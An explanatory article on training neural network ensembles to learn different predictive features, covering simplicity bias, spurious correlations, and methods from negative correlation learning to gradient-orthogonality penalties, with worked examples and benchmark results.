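# Training Ensembles of Neural Networks to Learn Different Predictive Features

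## Why separately trained networks miss the same feature

Diversification methods in machine learning train several neural networks for one task and penalise them for relying on the same evidence. The reason is that, in ordinary training, when the data offer several equally good ways to predict the right answer, a network often learns only the easiest one, and further networks trained in the same way learn it too. This only causes problems when people use the network on data where the easiest way no longer works.

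A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cow" or "camel". A neural network classifier has many adjustable parameters, called weights, which start out random. To set them, the gradient descent algorithm takes a batch of labelled examples, computes how the error on them would change if each weight moved a little, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. After many such steps, the average error on the training examples is usually close to zero. Ordinary training, which only minimises this average error, is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

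An ensemble is a set of models for the same task. Practitioners usually build one by training the same kind of network several times, starting from different random weights and with the examples in a different order each time, and averaging the predictions. They hope the members will make different mistakes, so that the average is right more often than any one member.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

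*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates the problem with training photographs that show only cows on grass and camels on sand, which are two of the four possible combinations of animal and background.

| Photograph | In the training data? | Label going by the animal | Label going by the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Yes | Cow | Cow |
| Camel on sand | Yes | Camel | Camel |
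| Cow on sand | No | Cow | Camel |
| Camel on grass | No | Camel | Cow |

A classifier that responds only to the animal and one that responds only to the background would both be right on every training photograph. They would also be right on every new photograph from the same source, so the usual test on held-out data can't tell them apart. They would give different answers only for cows on sand and camels on grass.

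The animal and the background are both features, which are properties of the input that a model can use to predict the label. When the task is to recognise animals, the animal is the core feature. It defines the label and still predicts it when the data change. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not in the data the model will be used on. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between an invariant feature, which determines the label, and a spurious feature, whose correlation with the label varies across environments.

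The photographs alone don't determine which feature is spurious. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* that the same data could serve a task in which the labels refer to the background. If the task were to sort the photographs by terrain, the animal would be the spurious feature.

Two features are completely correlated when they agree on every training example, as they do here. The task is then underspecified, meaning that several different functions fit the data equally well. Lee and colleagues formalize this with the set of all functions whose average error on the training distribution is at most some small number ε. Under complete correlation, the animal classifier and the background classifier both belong to this set even at ε = 0, and adding more photographs of cows on grass would not remove either one.

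If the training data included a few cows on sand, the correlation would be incomplete. The background classifier would get those photographs wrong, and a practitioner could give them enough extra weight to push training away from that classifier. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) state in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* that most work on spurious features relies on reweighting or repeating such exceptions. When the correlation is complete, there are no exceptions to reweight or repeat.

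The problem in the toy example of the cow and the camel also occurs in practice. Lee and colleagues cite a chest X-ray collection in which many images of patients with a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, also show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier can learn to recognise the drain and then do badly on patients who have not yet been treated, for whom a diagnosis is most useful.

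### What makes one feature simpler than another

Underspecification explains why a network could end up with either classifier, but not why one network after another ends up with the same one. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore more complex ones that predict equally well. Earlier writers had used "simple" loosely, but Shah and colleagues gave it a definition based on counting.

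A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each label, and the border between the regions is its decision boundary. A feature is simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer linear pieces to reach the best accuracy possible using that feature alone.

Their artificial data show how the count works. In a "linear" coordinate, one class has values between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so a single cut at zero separates them. In a "5-slab" coordinate, the classes alternate across five stretches of the line, so a boundary needs four pieces to classify every example correctly. Either coordinate alone predicts the label perfectly.

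In the running example, the background is plausibly the simpler feature. The amount of green in the lower half of the picture would be enough to tell grass from sand, whereas an animal's outline changes with its pose, its distance and the camera angle. But nobody can count the linear pieces for real photographs, so Shah and colleagues worked with artificial data and with images they made by stacking a handwritten digit from MNIST on a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. In training, a 0 always comes with a car and a 1 always comes with a truck. The digit is treated as the simple feature by analogy with the linear coordinate.

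### Testing which feature a network uses

High accuracy on the training distribution does not show which feature a network uses. Shah and colleagues therefore broke the link between one feature and the label at test time and measured the change in accuracy. In the cow and camel example, this would mean pasting each animal onto grass or sand at random. A classifier that uses only the animal would still label every image correctly, while one that uses only the background would do no better than chance, which is 50% for two equally common classes.

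The same idea extends to any number of features. Teney and colleagues built images from four blocks, each from a different dataset, and made four test sets. Each test set randomises every block except one. An accuracy of 50% means that the network makes no use of the remaining block. (The 32 networks that they trained in the ordinary way all scored at chance on every block but the digit.)

GoogLeNet, a network trained on the car and truck pictures alone, reached 95.4% accuracy, so a network that sorts the stacked images by vehicle should not be expected to do much better. A network that gave the digit overwhelming weight and the vehicle a little would also be about 50% accurate with the digits randomised, so that result alone does not show that a network ignores the vehicle. To rule out a small reliance on the vehicle, Shah and colleagues compared the raw scores that a network computes before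 it assigns a label. Swapping the vehicles at random left the distribution of those scores essentially unchanged.

Four standard image networks trained on the stacked pictures relied entirely on the digit. They still ranked the two classes perfectly when the vehicles were randomised, but did no better than chance when the digits were. On the artificial data, networks of several designs used only the linear coordinate, even when the data also contained 249 complex coordinates that each predicted the label perfectly. Changing the optimiser, the activation function, the size of the initial weights or the usual safeguards against overfitting made no difference. The networks were able to learn the complex coordinates, since they reached 100% with the same number of examples when Shah and colleagues removed the simple one.

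A proof exists for one small case. The data have *d* coordinates, of which the first is linear, the second is a 3-slab and the rest are noise. The network has one hidden layer of *k* units. After a constant number of gradient steps, each unit's weight on the linear coordinate has a size close to 2/√*k*. Its weight on the 3-slab coordinate is at most on the order of 1/(√(*dk*) · log *d*), hardly different from its random starting value. The ratio of the linear weight to the 3-slab weight therefore grows at least roughly as √*d*.

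The layout of the 3-slab coordinate may explain why separately trained networks miss it. One class sits at 0 and the other at −1 or +1 with equal probability, so on average the coordinate has no linear correlation with the label. It therefore gives gradient descent very little signal in its first steps. Within a few steps, the network has used the linear coordinate to remove most of the error that could have driven further learning.

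Networks can rely on a simpler feature even when a more complex one predicts better. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with a noisy linear coordinate, which allowed at most 95% accuracy, and 7-slab coordinates, which allowed 100%. The networks relied on the linear coordinate and got about 95% on test data, even after a search over 180 combinations of training settings for each network. So the bias toward simple features can reduce accuracy on data like the training data, as well as on changed data.

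How far this applies to natural images is less certain. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that it holds more widely. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) noted that the earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because the field had no general and rigorous definition of a feature. They gave a definition and established the bias under it, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

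### Why an ordinary ensemble does not help

Averaging the predictions of several networks removes errors only if the networks make them on different examples. If ten networks all classify by background, all ten will label a cow on sand as a camel, and averaging their predictions will give the same wrong label.

Shah and colleagues tested this on artificial data with an even noisier linear coordinate and noise-free 7-slab coordinates. The linear coordinate by itself allows 75% accuracy. The separately trained networks all relied on it and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of 3, 5 and 10 networks scored 75%, the same as a single network.

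Ensembles did help in a companion experiment where every coordinate was a 5-slab, so that no feature was simpler than another. Networks with different random starting weights learned to use different coordinates. Each scored about 75%, this time because the networks overfitted the small training set, and ensembles of 5 and 10 improved on that by approximately 15% and 20%. Random starting weights therefore do produce variety, but only among features that are about equally simple. Shah and colleagues suggest that ensembles in practice may improve results by combining several simple, noisy features, such as colour and texture, while still missing complex ones such as shape.

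Active learning, in which an algorithm requests human labels for the examples where the model is least certain, fails on cases like a cow on sand. *Active Learning of Robust Models* explains that a model that has learned the spurious feature also derives its confidence from that feature. The model is therefore highly confident across a large region where its predictions are wrong, and the algorithm never requests labels there. An ensemble has the same defect when its networks all agree.

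### Mix rate

Diversification methods that use unlabelled photographs need some of them to show cows on sand or camels on grass, and the proportion matters. Daniels and colleagues call this proportion the mix rate, meaning the share of examples on which the features indicate different labels. For two features *C*₁ and *C*₂, it is the probability that *C*₁(*x*) ≠ *C*₂(*x*) for an example *x* from the unlabelled set.

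In a set of 1,000 photographs, 400 show cows on grass, 350 camels on sand, 150 cows on sand and 100 camels on grass. Animal and background conflict in 250, so the mix rate is 0.25. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, instead use the "spurious ratio", the share of examples on which the spurious feature and the true label agree. Here it is 0.75, and in general the mix rate equals one minus the spurious ratio. Lee and colleagues' "mix ratio" is a different quantity, which describes how far the labelled training data depart from complete correlation.

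The training set, in which animal and background are completely correlated, has a mix rate of 0. Pasting the animals onto random backgrounds gives a mix rate of 0.5. At a mix rate of 1, every animal is on the wrong background, so the background again predicts the label perfectly, but in reverse. Benoit and colleagues found that diversification methods are highly sensitive to the mix rate, and that diversity alone is not enough for good performance on changed data.

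Average accuracy can be misleading. In this example, the background classifier is right on the 75% of the 1,000 photographs where the two features agree, but it is wrong on every photograph of a cow on sand. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where the model does worst.

### The datasets that recur

Many experiments use an easier variant that replaces the cars and trucks below the digits with pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) paired the digits 0 and 1 with coats and dresses. They tested ordinarily trained networks on images where the digit was random and the lower picture indicated the label. Accuracy was 52.9% with clothing and 50.0% with vehicles, both close to guessing and consistent with Shah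 and colleagues' findings.

Waterbirds consists of pictures of waterbirds and land birds against water or land. Most birds appear in their usual surroundings, but a minority do not. Lee and colleagues made a harder version, Waterbirds-CC, by deleting that minority from the training data, which makes the correlation between bird type and background complete. Waterbirds-CC also tests ordinary ensembles on images closer to real photographs. An ensemble of two separately trained networks had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Using a few labels from the new distribution to choose the better of the two raised it only to 36.0%, as would be expected if both had learned the same feature.

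CelebA is a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. The label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender. In the completely correlated version, CelebA-CC, the training data contain only blond women and dark-haired men.

Researchers did not build the correlations into the other two datasets, and nobody can say exactly which spurious features they contain. Camelyon17 consists of medical images from several hospitals, for detecting tumours. The test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. The version Lee and colleagues used has 455,954 labelled images and 600,030 unlabelled ones. Office-Home covers 65 object categories in four styles: art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs. Pagliardini and colleagues trained on the product pictures and clip art and tested on the photographs.

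Pooled results on natural datasets like these can hide failures caused by spurious correlations. On many benchmarks, models that do better on familiar data also do better on changed data, which researchers have commonly taken as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. In 2025, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* showed that this pattern can be an artefact of pooling different kinds of test example, and that it does not hold within some coherent subsets of widely used benchmarks.

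## From diverse predictions to orthogonal gradients, 1995–2020

Interest in diverse ensembles is older than the work on simplicity bias, and it began with models that predict a number instead of a label. In 1995, Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed exactly how much an ensemble gains when its members disagree. Let *fᵢ* be the prediction of member *i* for some input, *f̄* the average of all the predictions, and *y* the correct value. Then:

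(*f̄* − *y*)² = average of (*fᵢ* − *y*)² − average of (*fᵢ* − *f̄*)²

The squared error of the ensemble equals the average squared error of its members minus their average squared distance from the ensemble's prediction. Krogh and Vedelsby called this last term the ambiguity.

Suppose the correct value is 10 and two networks predict 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The ensemble predicts 11, so its squared error is only 1. The difference of 9 is the ambiguity, which is the average squared distance of the two predictions from 11. If the first network had predicted 12 instead of 8, its squared error would still be 4, but both predictions would be too high. The ensemble would then predict 13, with a squared error of 9 and an ambiguity of 1.

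The ambiguity doesn't depend on *y*, so it can be measured on unlabelled examples. It is never negative, so the ensemble is never worse than its members are on average. Krogh and Vedelsby wrote, "We want the networks to disagree!", on the condition that the members' own errors do not rise. That condition is hard to meet. When they withheld a different 40 of 200 training examples from each of five networks, the ensemble's error was the same as when every network was trained on all 200.

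The formula holds only for squared error and ensembles that average their members' predictions, although people often cite it as the reason all ensembles work. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) derived counterparts for other loss functions, including cross-entropy, which is common in classification. They argue that diversity should be balanced against the members' own errors rather than maximised.

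### Penalties on similar predictions

Negative correlation learning puts this balance into the loss function. Liu and Yao (1999), in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation*, trained all members at the same time, with a penalty on correlation between them. In the version that Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005) analysed in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, member *i* minimises

½(*fᵢ* − *y*)² + λ(*fᵢ* − *f̄*) · Σ(*fⱼ* − *f̄*),

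where the sum runs over the other members and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Deviations from an average add up to zero, so the second term is just −λ(*fᵢ* − *f̄*)². A member can lower it by moving away from the ensemble's prediction.

Gradient descent lowers a network's prediction when (*fᵢ* − *y*) − λ(*fᵢ* − *f̄*) is positive and raises it when this quantity is negative. For the network that predicted 8 when the correct value was 10 and the ensemble predicted 11, the quantity is −2 at λ = 0 and +1 at λ = 1. At λ = 0, which is ordinary separate training, the prediction therefore rises towards 10. At λ = 1, it falls further below the correct value because the ensemble's prediction is too high. Brown and colleagues point out that λ = 1 amounts to training the whole ensemble as a single model.

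Training classifiers in this fully joint way works badly. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, found that members shift their outputs in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel in the average. This makes the ensemble look diverse on the training data, but the diversity does not carry over to new data. On the ImageNet photograph collection, five jointly trained ResNet-18 networks reached 62.74% accuracy, against 68.10% for five trained separately. Joint training was also worse for the other seven designs they tried.

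Today, practitioners usually leave the penalty out. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommended "deep ensembles", ordinary ensembles of five networks by default, each trained on all the data. Bagging, an older technique that trains each network on its own random resample of the data, made the results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. But Shah and colleagues found that every member of an ordinary ensemble can miss the same feature.

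### Why accurate classifiers agree on the training data

Penalizing similar predictions has a basic problem in classification, because two networks that both give the correct label a high probability can differ much only if one lowers it. Suppose each gives the correct label, "cow", a probability of 0.99. The loss, which is the negative logarithm of the average probability, is about 0.01. If one network's probability drops to 0.60, the average drops to 0.795 and the loss rises to 0.23. When models predict numbers, one model's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, but no network can give "cow" a probability above 1 to offset the other's lower probability.

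Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, measured the effect of encouraging diversity by training 574 ensembles with four kinds of penalty or reward for diverse predictions on the training data. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, but harmed 61% of 134 ensembles of large ones and made no significant difference to another 29%. On ImageNet, the strongest setting lowered accuracy from 71.49% to 70.16%. Large networks are confident and correct on most examples, and most of the predictions that became more diverse would otherwise have been correct. The pattern was the same on CIFAR10.1, a newer test set with a somewhat different distribution.

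The problem is clearest when the two features are completely correlated. On the cow and camel photographs, a penalty on agreement would steer training away from the combination of an animal classifier and a background classifier, which is the pair that someone looking for both features would want.

### Orthogonal input gradients

Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, let the models agree on the training examples but penalised similarity between their input gradients. A model's input gradient is the vector of rates at which its output changes with each part of the input. Two models can give the same output for a photograph of an animal even if one is sensitive to changes in the animal and the other to changes in the background. Their input gradients then point in different directions, and the models can give different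 answers on photographs unlike those in the training set.

In a simple numerical example, each photograph is reduced to two coordinates. The first, *x*₁, is positive for a cow's shape and negative for a camel's. The second, *x*₂, is positive for grass and negative for sand. The animal classifier computes *f* = *x*₁, the background classifier computes *g* = *x*₂, and each predicts "cow" if its result is positive and "camel" if it is negative. Both predict "cow" for a cow on grass at (3, 2) and "camel" for a camel on sand at (−3, −2), but their predictions differ for a cow on sand at (3, −2). The input gradient of *f* is (1, 0) everywhere and that of *g* is (0, 1), so the gradients are orthogonal even where the predictions are the same.

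The measure of alignment is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It has a statistical meaning. Add to the input *x* a small random vector δ whose components are independent Gaussian numbers with variance σ². For small δ, the outputs change by approximately

Δ*f* ≈ ∇*f* · δ and Δ*g* ≈ ∇*g* · δ,

where ∇*f* and ∇*g* are the input gradients at *x*. Multiplying the two changes and averaging over δ removes every product of two different components of δ, because these are independent with mean zero. Each squared component contributes σ², so the covariance is σ² ∇*f* · ∇*g*. The standard deviations of the two changes are σ|∇*f*| and σ|∇*g*|. Dividing the covariance by both gives the correlation:

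corr(Δ*f*, Δ*g*) = (∇*f* · ∇*g*) / (|∇*f*| |∇*g*|) = cos(∇*f*, ∇*g*)

Both changes are weighted sums of the same Gaussian numbers, so they are independent if their correlation is zero. Their mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one change tells you about the other, is −½ ln(1 − cos²). It is zero when the gradients are orthogonal and grows without limit as they line up in either the same or opposite directions, which is why the cosine is squared.

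For the animal and background classifiers, Δ*f* is the first component of δ and Δ*g* is the second, so knowing one reveals nothing about the other. A third classifier that computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ also classifies both training photographs correctly. Its gradient is (1, 1), which has a squared cosine of 0.5 with the gradient of *f*, and the mutual information is about 0.35. The penalty therefore discourages pairing the animal classifier with one that blends both features.

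Ross and colleagues call two models locally independent if their gradients are orthogonal at every input. Their method, local independence training, minimises

Σ (ordinary loss of each model) + λ Σ cos²(∇*f*ₐ, ∇*f*ᵦ),

with the second sum over all pairs of models, averaged over the training inputs. The penalty needs no labels.

The 2018 paper also defines what a complete search would find. For a required training accuracy, a set of models that all reach it and are locally independent of each other is complete if no other model of that accuracy is locally independent of them all. A maximal set is the largest such set. If the input has *D* coordinates, a maximal set has at most *D* members, because a *D*-dimensional space has at most *D* mutually orthogonal directions. If the training data already determine the decision boundary, it has only one member. In practice, the user has to choose the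 number of models in advance, and choosing too many leads to models with low training accuracy.

### Tests on synthetic and tabular data

In one of the 2018 experiments, the label could be determined from eight coordinates by four different rules, each using its own pair. A network trained in the ordinary way learned a mixture of the four rules, while four networks trained with the penalty each came very close to one rule.

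Shah and colleagues instead reported that networks used one feature and ignored the rest. In the two-dimensional examples used to test the gradient penalty, at least, the competing rules were equally simple, as with *x*₁ and *x*₂, so a bias towards simplicity would not favour any one of them. Those examples show that the penalty can separate features that ordinary training blends, but they don't test whether it can recover a complex feature that a network would otherwise ignore in favour of a simpler one. Researchers began using gradient penalties for this purpose in 2021.

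*Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (Ross, Pan and colleagues, 2019) compared local independence training with negative correlation learning. On two-dimensional data with gaps between the training points, separately trained networks had almost identical decision boundaries. Negative correlation learning gave both models the same boundary at low λ, and at λ = 2 or more, one of the two models guessed randomly. At an intermediate λ found by search, negative correlation learning shifted the boundaries inside the training data but not outside. Local independence training gave clearly different boundaries over a wide range of λ.

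For real data, they trained on the half of each dataset closest to its centre and tested on the rest. They also predicted deaths in hospital from the records of intensive care patients. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Test | Separate training | Negative correlation | Local independence |
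|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom, outer half | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Ionosphere, outer half | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Sonar, outer half | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| SPECTF, outer half | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Electricity, outer half | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Hospital deaths, 1,000 training examples | 0.684 | 0.697 | 0.711 |
| Hospital deaths, full data | 0.750 | 0.753 | 0.750 |

The gains were large on two datasets and small or absent on the other three. With the full hospital data of about a million patient visits, the gain disappeared, and tuning on validation data consistently selected the weakest penalty available. Ross and colleagues suggest that small or selectively restricted datasets leave more ambiguity about which rule is right, so independent models help more. Training took about 1.5 times as long as for separate networks, because gradient descent on a penalty that contains gradients requires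 second derivatives.

These scores don't show which features the models used, but the hospital data provide some evidence. High creatinine in the blood is a sign of kidney failure, but the ordinarily trained networks associated it with a somewhat lower risk of death, which confused the two clinicians who looked at the results. The networks had instead used blood urea nitrogen, another kidney measure that carries much of the same information. In a pair trained with the penalty, one network associated high creatinine with a higher risk, as the clinicians would expect.

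### Gradient penalties on images

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, applied a similar penalty to computer security. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, too slightly for people to notice, to make a network fail. Attackers often compute the change on a network of their own and rely on it fooling the target too. Kariyappa and Qureshi penalised the cosine between the members' loss gradients, the directions in which a small change to the input raises each member's error fastest. They did not square the cosine, so the ideal for two models is opposite gradients, where a small change that raises one model's error lowers the other's.

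On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the accuracy of five ResNet-20 networks under the most damaging attack from 8.6% to 50.0%. When the attack's changes were three times as large, accuracy rose only from 3.2% to 11.7%. Here too, gradient diversity lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs, from 88.9% to 84.0%. A gradient describes a model only very close to a given input. According to *LOTOS* (2024), work from 2021 suggested that misaligned gradients are not enough, and that the gradients must also change slowly between nearby inputs.

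Orthogonal pixel gradients also do not guarantee that networks learn different features. Suppose one network uses only the even-numbered pixels of a photograph and another only the odd-numbered ones. Their input gradients are exactly orthogonal, yet both can measure how green the picture is, and both will misclassify a cow on sand as a camel. Ross and colleagues warned of this problem in 2018, and of a second one. Some pixels, such as those at the edge of a handwritten digit, never change in the training data. A network can put an enormous weight on such a pixel, which turns its gradient away from the other network's without affecting any training prediction.

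Their remedy was to compress the images first with an autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each image with a few numbers, and to take gradients with respect to those numbers. They tried it on dSprites, a collection of pictures of simple shapes, using labelled data in which the shape's size, horizontal position and vertical position were completely correlated. An ordinary classifier relied on a mixture of all three. Of three classifiers trained with the penalty, two separated horizontal from vertical position almost perfectly. The third relied mainly on size but was less accurate, even on the training data, because the autoencoder's numbers mixed size with position. The autoencoder had been trained on the full collection, including unlabelled pictures in which the three features were not completely correlated.

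## Penalising models that respond to the same inputs, 2021–2023

Ross and colleagues had shown that a gradient penalty can separate rules that are about equally simple. In 2021, Teney and colleagues used a similar penalty against the simplicity bias, testing it on images in which ordinary networks learn one of four predictive features and ignore the other three. Their idea came from debiasing methods, which train one network that is biased by design, for instance because it sees only part of the input, and then a second network that has to differ from it. Teney and colleagues reasoned that the simplicity bias already makes every ordinary network biased, so they dropped the deliberately biased network and trained many networks of the same design. They noticed how close this was to local independence training only after writing the paper.

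### A penalty on every pair of networks

Each network in this method has a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, *h*, and a classifier, which turns *h* into a score for each label. All the networks share the same extractor, which does not change during training, but each has its own classifier. In the main experiment, the extractor leaves the image unchanged, so *h* is the image's pixels.

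The classifiers have the same design but different random starting weights, and they train in parallel on the same batches of examples. At each step, every classifier computes its ordinary loss and the gradient of its highest score with respect to *h*. The algorithm takes the dot product of these gradients for every pair of classifiers and adds up the results. The whole collection minimises

Σ (ordinary loss of each classifier) + λ ΣΣ ∇*gᵢ*(*h*) · ∇*gⱼ*(*h*),

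where *gᵢ* is the highest score of classifier *i*, and the double sum runs over all pairs of classifiers and all training points. With 32 classifiers there are 496 pairs, and with 96 there are 4,560. As before, λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Unlike the squared cosine in local independence training, the dot product depends on the gradients' lengths as well as the angle between them, and it keeps falling as that angle increases past 90 degrees.

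A Taylor expansion explains why this should make the classifiers give different answers on unfamiliar images. For a small step ε away from a training point *h*,

*g*(*h* + ε) ≈ *g*(*h*) + ∇*g*(*h*) · ε.

Two classifiers that both fit the training point have nearly the same score at *h*, so the first terms cancel when one score is subtracted from the other:

*g*₁(*h* + ε) − *g*₂(*h* + ε) ≈ (∇*g*₁ − ∇*g*₂) · ε.

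If the gradients are identical, the classifiers agree everywhere near *h*. The squared length of the difference between the gradients is |∇*g*₁|² + |∇*g*₂|² − 2 ∇*g*₁ · ∇*g*₂. For gradients of a given length, a lower dot product therefore means a larger average disagreement over all directions of ε.

In the two-coordinate version of the cow and camel photographs, the animal classifier *x*₁ and the background classifier *x*₂ both give a cow on grass at (2, 2) a score of 2. For a cow on sand at (2, −2), the first score is still 2 but the second is −2. These classifiers are linear, so the approximation is exact at any distance. For a real network it holds only close to the training point, and a photograph of a cow on a beach is far from any photograph of a cow in a meadow. The average over all directions of ε also includes directions in which real photographs never vary, which turned out to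 be the method's main weakness.

### Recovering the ignored blocks

The main experiment used the greyscale images made of four blocks, which show a handwritten 0 or 1, a photographed house number 0 or 1 from the SVHN dataset, a pullover or coat, and a car or truck. In the 51,200 training images, all four blocks match the label. Each block has its own test set of 10,240 images. The networks are small, with two hidden layers of 16 units, and their input images are shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels.

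Cars are hard to tell from trucks at this size. Teney and colleagues also trained networks on images in which only one block predicted the label, to find out how well a network could do. The accuracies of these networks are the ceilings in the table. The last column is the share of the distance from 50% to the ceiling that the best of 32 penalised networks covered.

| Block | 32 ordinary networks | Best of 32 with the penalty | Ceiling | Share of the gap closed |
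|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 95.4% | 99.7% | 91% |
| House number | about 50% | 79.3% | 89.8% | 74% |
| Clothing | about 50% | 69.0% | 77.3% | 70% |
| Vehicle | about 50% | 59.6% | 68.4% | 52% |

The penalty therefore recovered more than half of what a network of this size could learn from each ignored block. Tripling the number of networks to 96 raised accuracy on vehicles, the hardest block, by only about two points, to 61.7%. That closed about 63% of the gap to the 68.7% ceiling reported with this result. Accuracy on the easy digit was 95.8%, nearly four points below ordinary training.

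The networks specialised in different blocks. The best network on house numbers scored between 51% and 52.2% on the other three blocks, and the best on handwritten digits was at chance on everything else. The best on vehicles was less specialised, as it also scored 56.1% on clothing. When a reviewer asked whether each network might simply blend simple and complex features, Teney and colleagues answered that nothing guarantees the networks will learn features a person would recognise. They argued that in a large enough set, each network should at least be too simple to split further into locally independent parts, as in the maximal sets that Ross and colleagues had defined.

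Luck explains little of these results, although reporting the best of many networks does make a method look better, because one of them may do well by chance. A network that guesses on 10,240 images typically scores about half a percentage point above or below 50%, and the best of 96 such networks, guessing independently, could be expected to score about 51.2%.

### Designs that did not work

The first version of the method trained the networks one after another, as the debiasing methods did, and penalised each new network for resembling the earlier ones. Teney and colleagues wrote the parallel version only as a baseline and were surprised when it did better. They tried hard to get the sequential version to match it but could not. Each new network differed only marginally from the last. On the four-block images, it would use another pixel of the handwritten digit and never a different block.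 This happened even when they trained a very large number of networks, and whether they compared each new network with its predecessor or with all the earlier ones.

A digit covers many pixels, and several of them are enough to tell a 0 from a 1. A network trained after the others can therefore easily satisfy the penalty by using different pixels of the same digit. When all the networks train together, the penalty applies to every pair from the start, before any network has come to rely on particular pixels.

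Teney and colleagues also tried more elaborate measures of gradient similarity: cosine distances, the determinant of the matrix of all pairwise dot products, and a smooth version of the largest dot product. None did better than summing the dot products. Squaring the gradients did not work at all, and rescaling them to a standard length did not help. Using the gradient of the highest score gave better results than using the gradient of the score for the correct label or of the loss.

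### Natural photographs and oracle selection

The same penalty brought smaller gains on natural images, although Teney and colleagues reported the best results at the time on both kinds of task they tried. The biased activity recognition dataset (BAR) has six classes, and the usual setting of each activity changes between training and testing. For instance, climbers appear on rock in the training pictures and on ice in the test pictures. PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Researchers train models on three of these styles and test them on the fourth.

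Here the extractor was a large pretrained network, a ResNet-50 for BAR and a ResNet-18 for PACS, and only the small classifiers on top were diverse. A ResNet averages each feature over the whole picture before passing it to the classifiers, so the penalty could still push two classifiers to use different features but could no longer push them to use different parts of the picture. The version that worked best multiplied each gradient by the feature values, so a feature absent from a picture did not count towards the similarity on that picture.

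In both experiments, Teney and colleagues reported the classifier that did best on the test set, which is oracle selection. On BAR they also used the test set to choose λ, because they found no reliable way to tune it without such data, and they did the same for the competing penalties. On PACS they used test accuracy to decide when to stop training the shared extractor. The results therefore show that the collection contained a better classifier, but a user with only the training data could not have identified it.

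They argue in defence that no method could do so from the training data alone, because completely correlated features leave the task underspecified however many examples there are. Their method still needs outside information, but only after training, when the user has a set of finished networks to choose from. Oracle selection gives an upper bound on what a good choice could achieve. In a real application, they say, the user would choose with separate labelled data from the new distribution, or have an expert inspect what each network responds to.

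This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but choosing among many networks requires a fair number of labels. Suppose one of 96 networks gets 61.7% on the vehicle test and the other 95 perform at chance. On 100 labelled images, the best of those 95 would be expected to score about 62%, so the choice would often be wrong. On 1,000 images, it would be expected to score about 54%, and the good network would usually score highest. A method that needs fewer networks makes the choice easier and reduces the compute needed for training.

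### Keeping the gradients on the data manifold

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, tried to reduce the number. They attributed the excess to networks that differ only in how they respond to unnatural images. An image with randomly coloured pixels almost never looks like a photograph. Natural images lie on a thin surface, the data manifold, within the space of all possible images, and this surface has far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Two networks can therefore have orthogonal gradients and still give the same label to every natural image, if they differ only in directions that leave this surface. The pair that used even and odd pixels is an example.

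Suppose an image has three coordinates. The first two are neighbouring background pixels, which are always equally green in real photographs, and the third describes the animal's shape. One network uses the first pixel and has gradient (1, 0, 0), while another uses the second and has gradient (0, 1, 0).

Real photographs vary only along (1, 1, 0), when the background changes, and (0, 0, 1), when the animal changes. The combination of these two directions nearest to (1, 0, 0) is (½, ½, 0), at a squared distance of ½. The new penalty is this squared distance between a network's gradient and the gradient's projection onto the manifold. It is zero for a network that averages the two background pixels, but if both networks do this, their gradients are the same and the penalty on similarity is at its maximum. Both penalties are zero if one network uses this average and the other uses the animal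 pixel.

The full loss is

average ordinary loss + λ₁ · average cos²(∇*fᵢ*, ∇*fⱼ*) + λ₂ · average |∇*fᵢ* − proj(∇*fᵢ*)|²,

where proj is the projection onto the manifold. The second term is the squared cosine of Ross and colleagues, in place of the dot product. (When they repeated the experiment on features from a ResNet, the dot product worked better, and Teney and colleagues write that they don't know why.)

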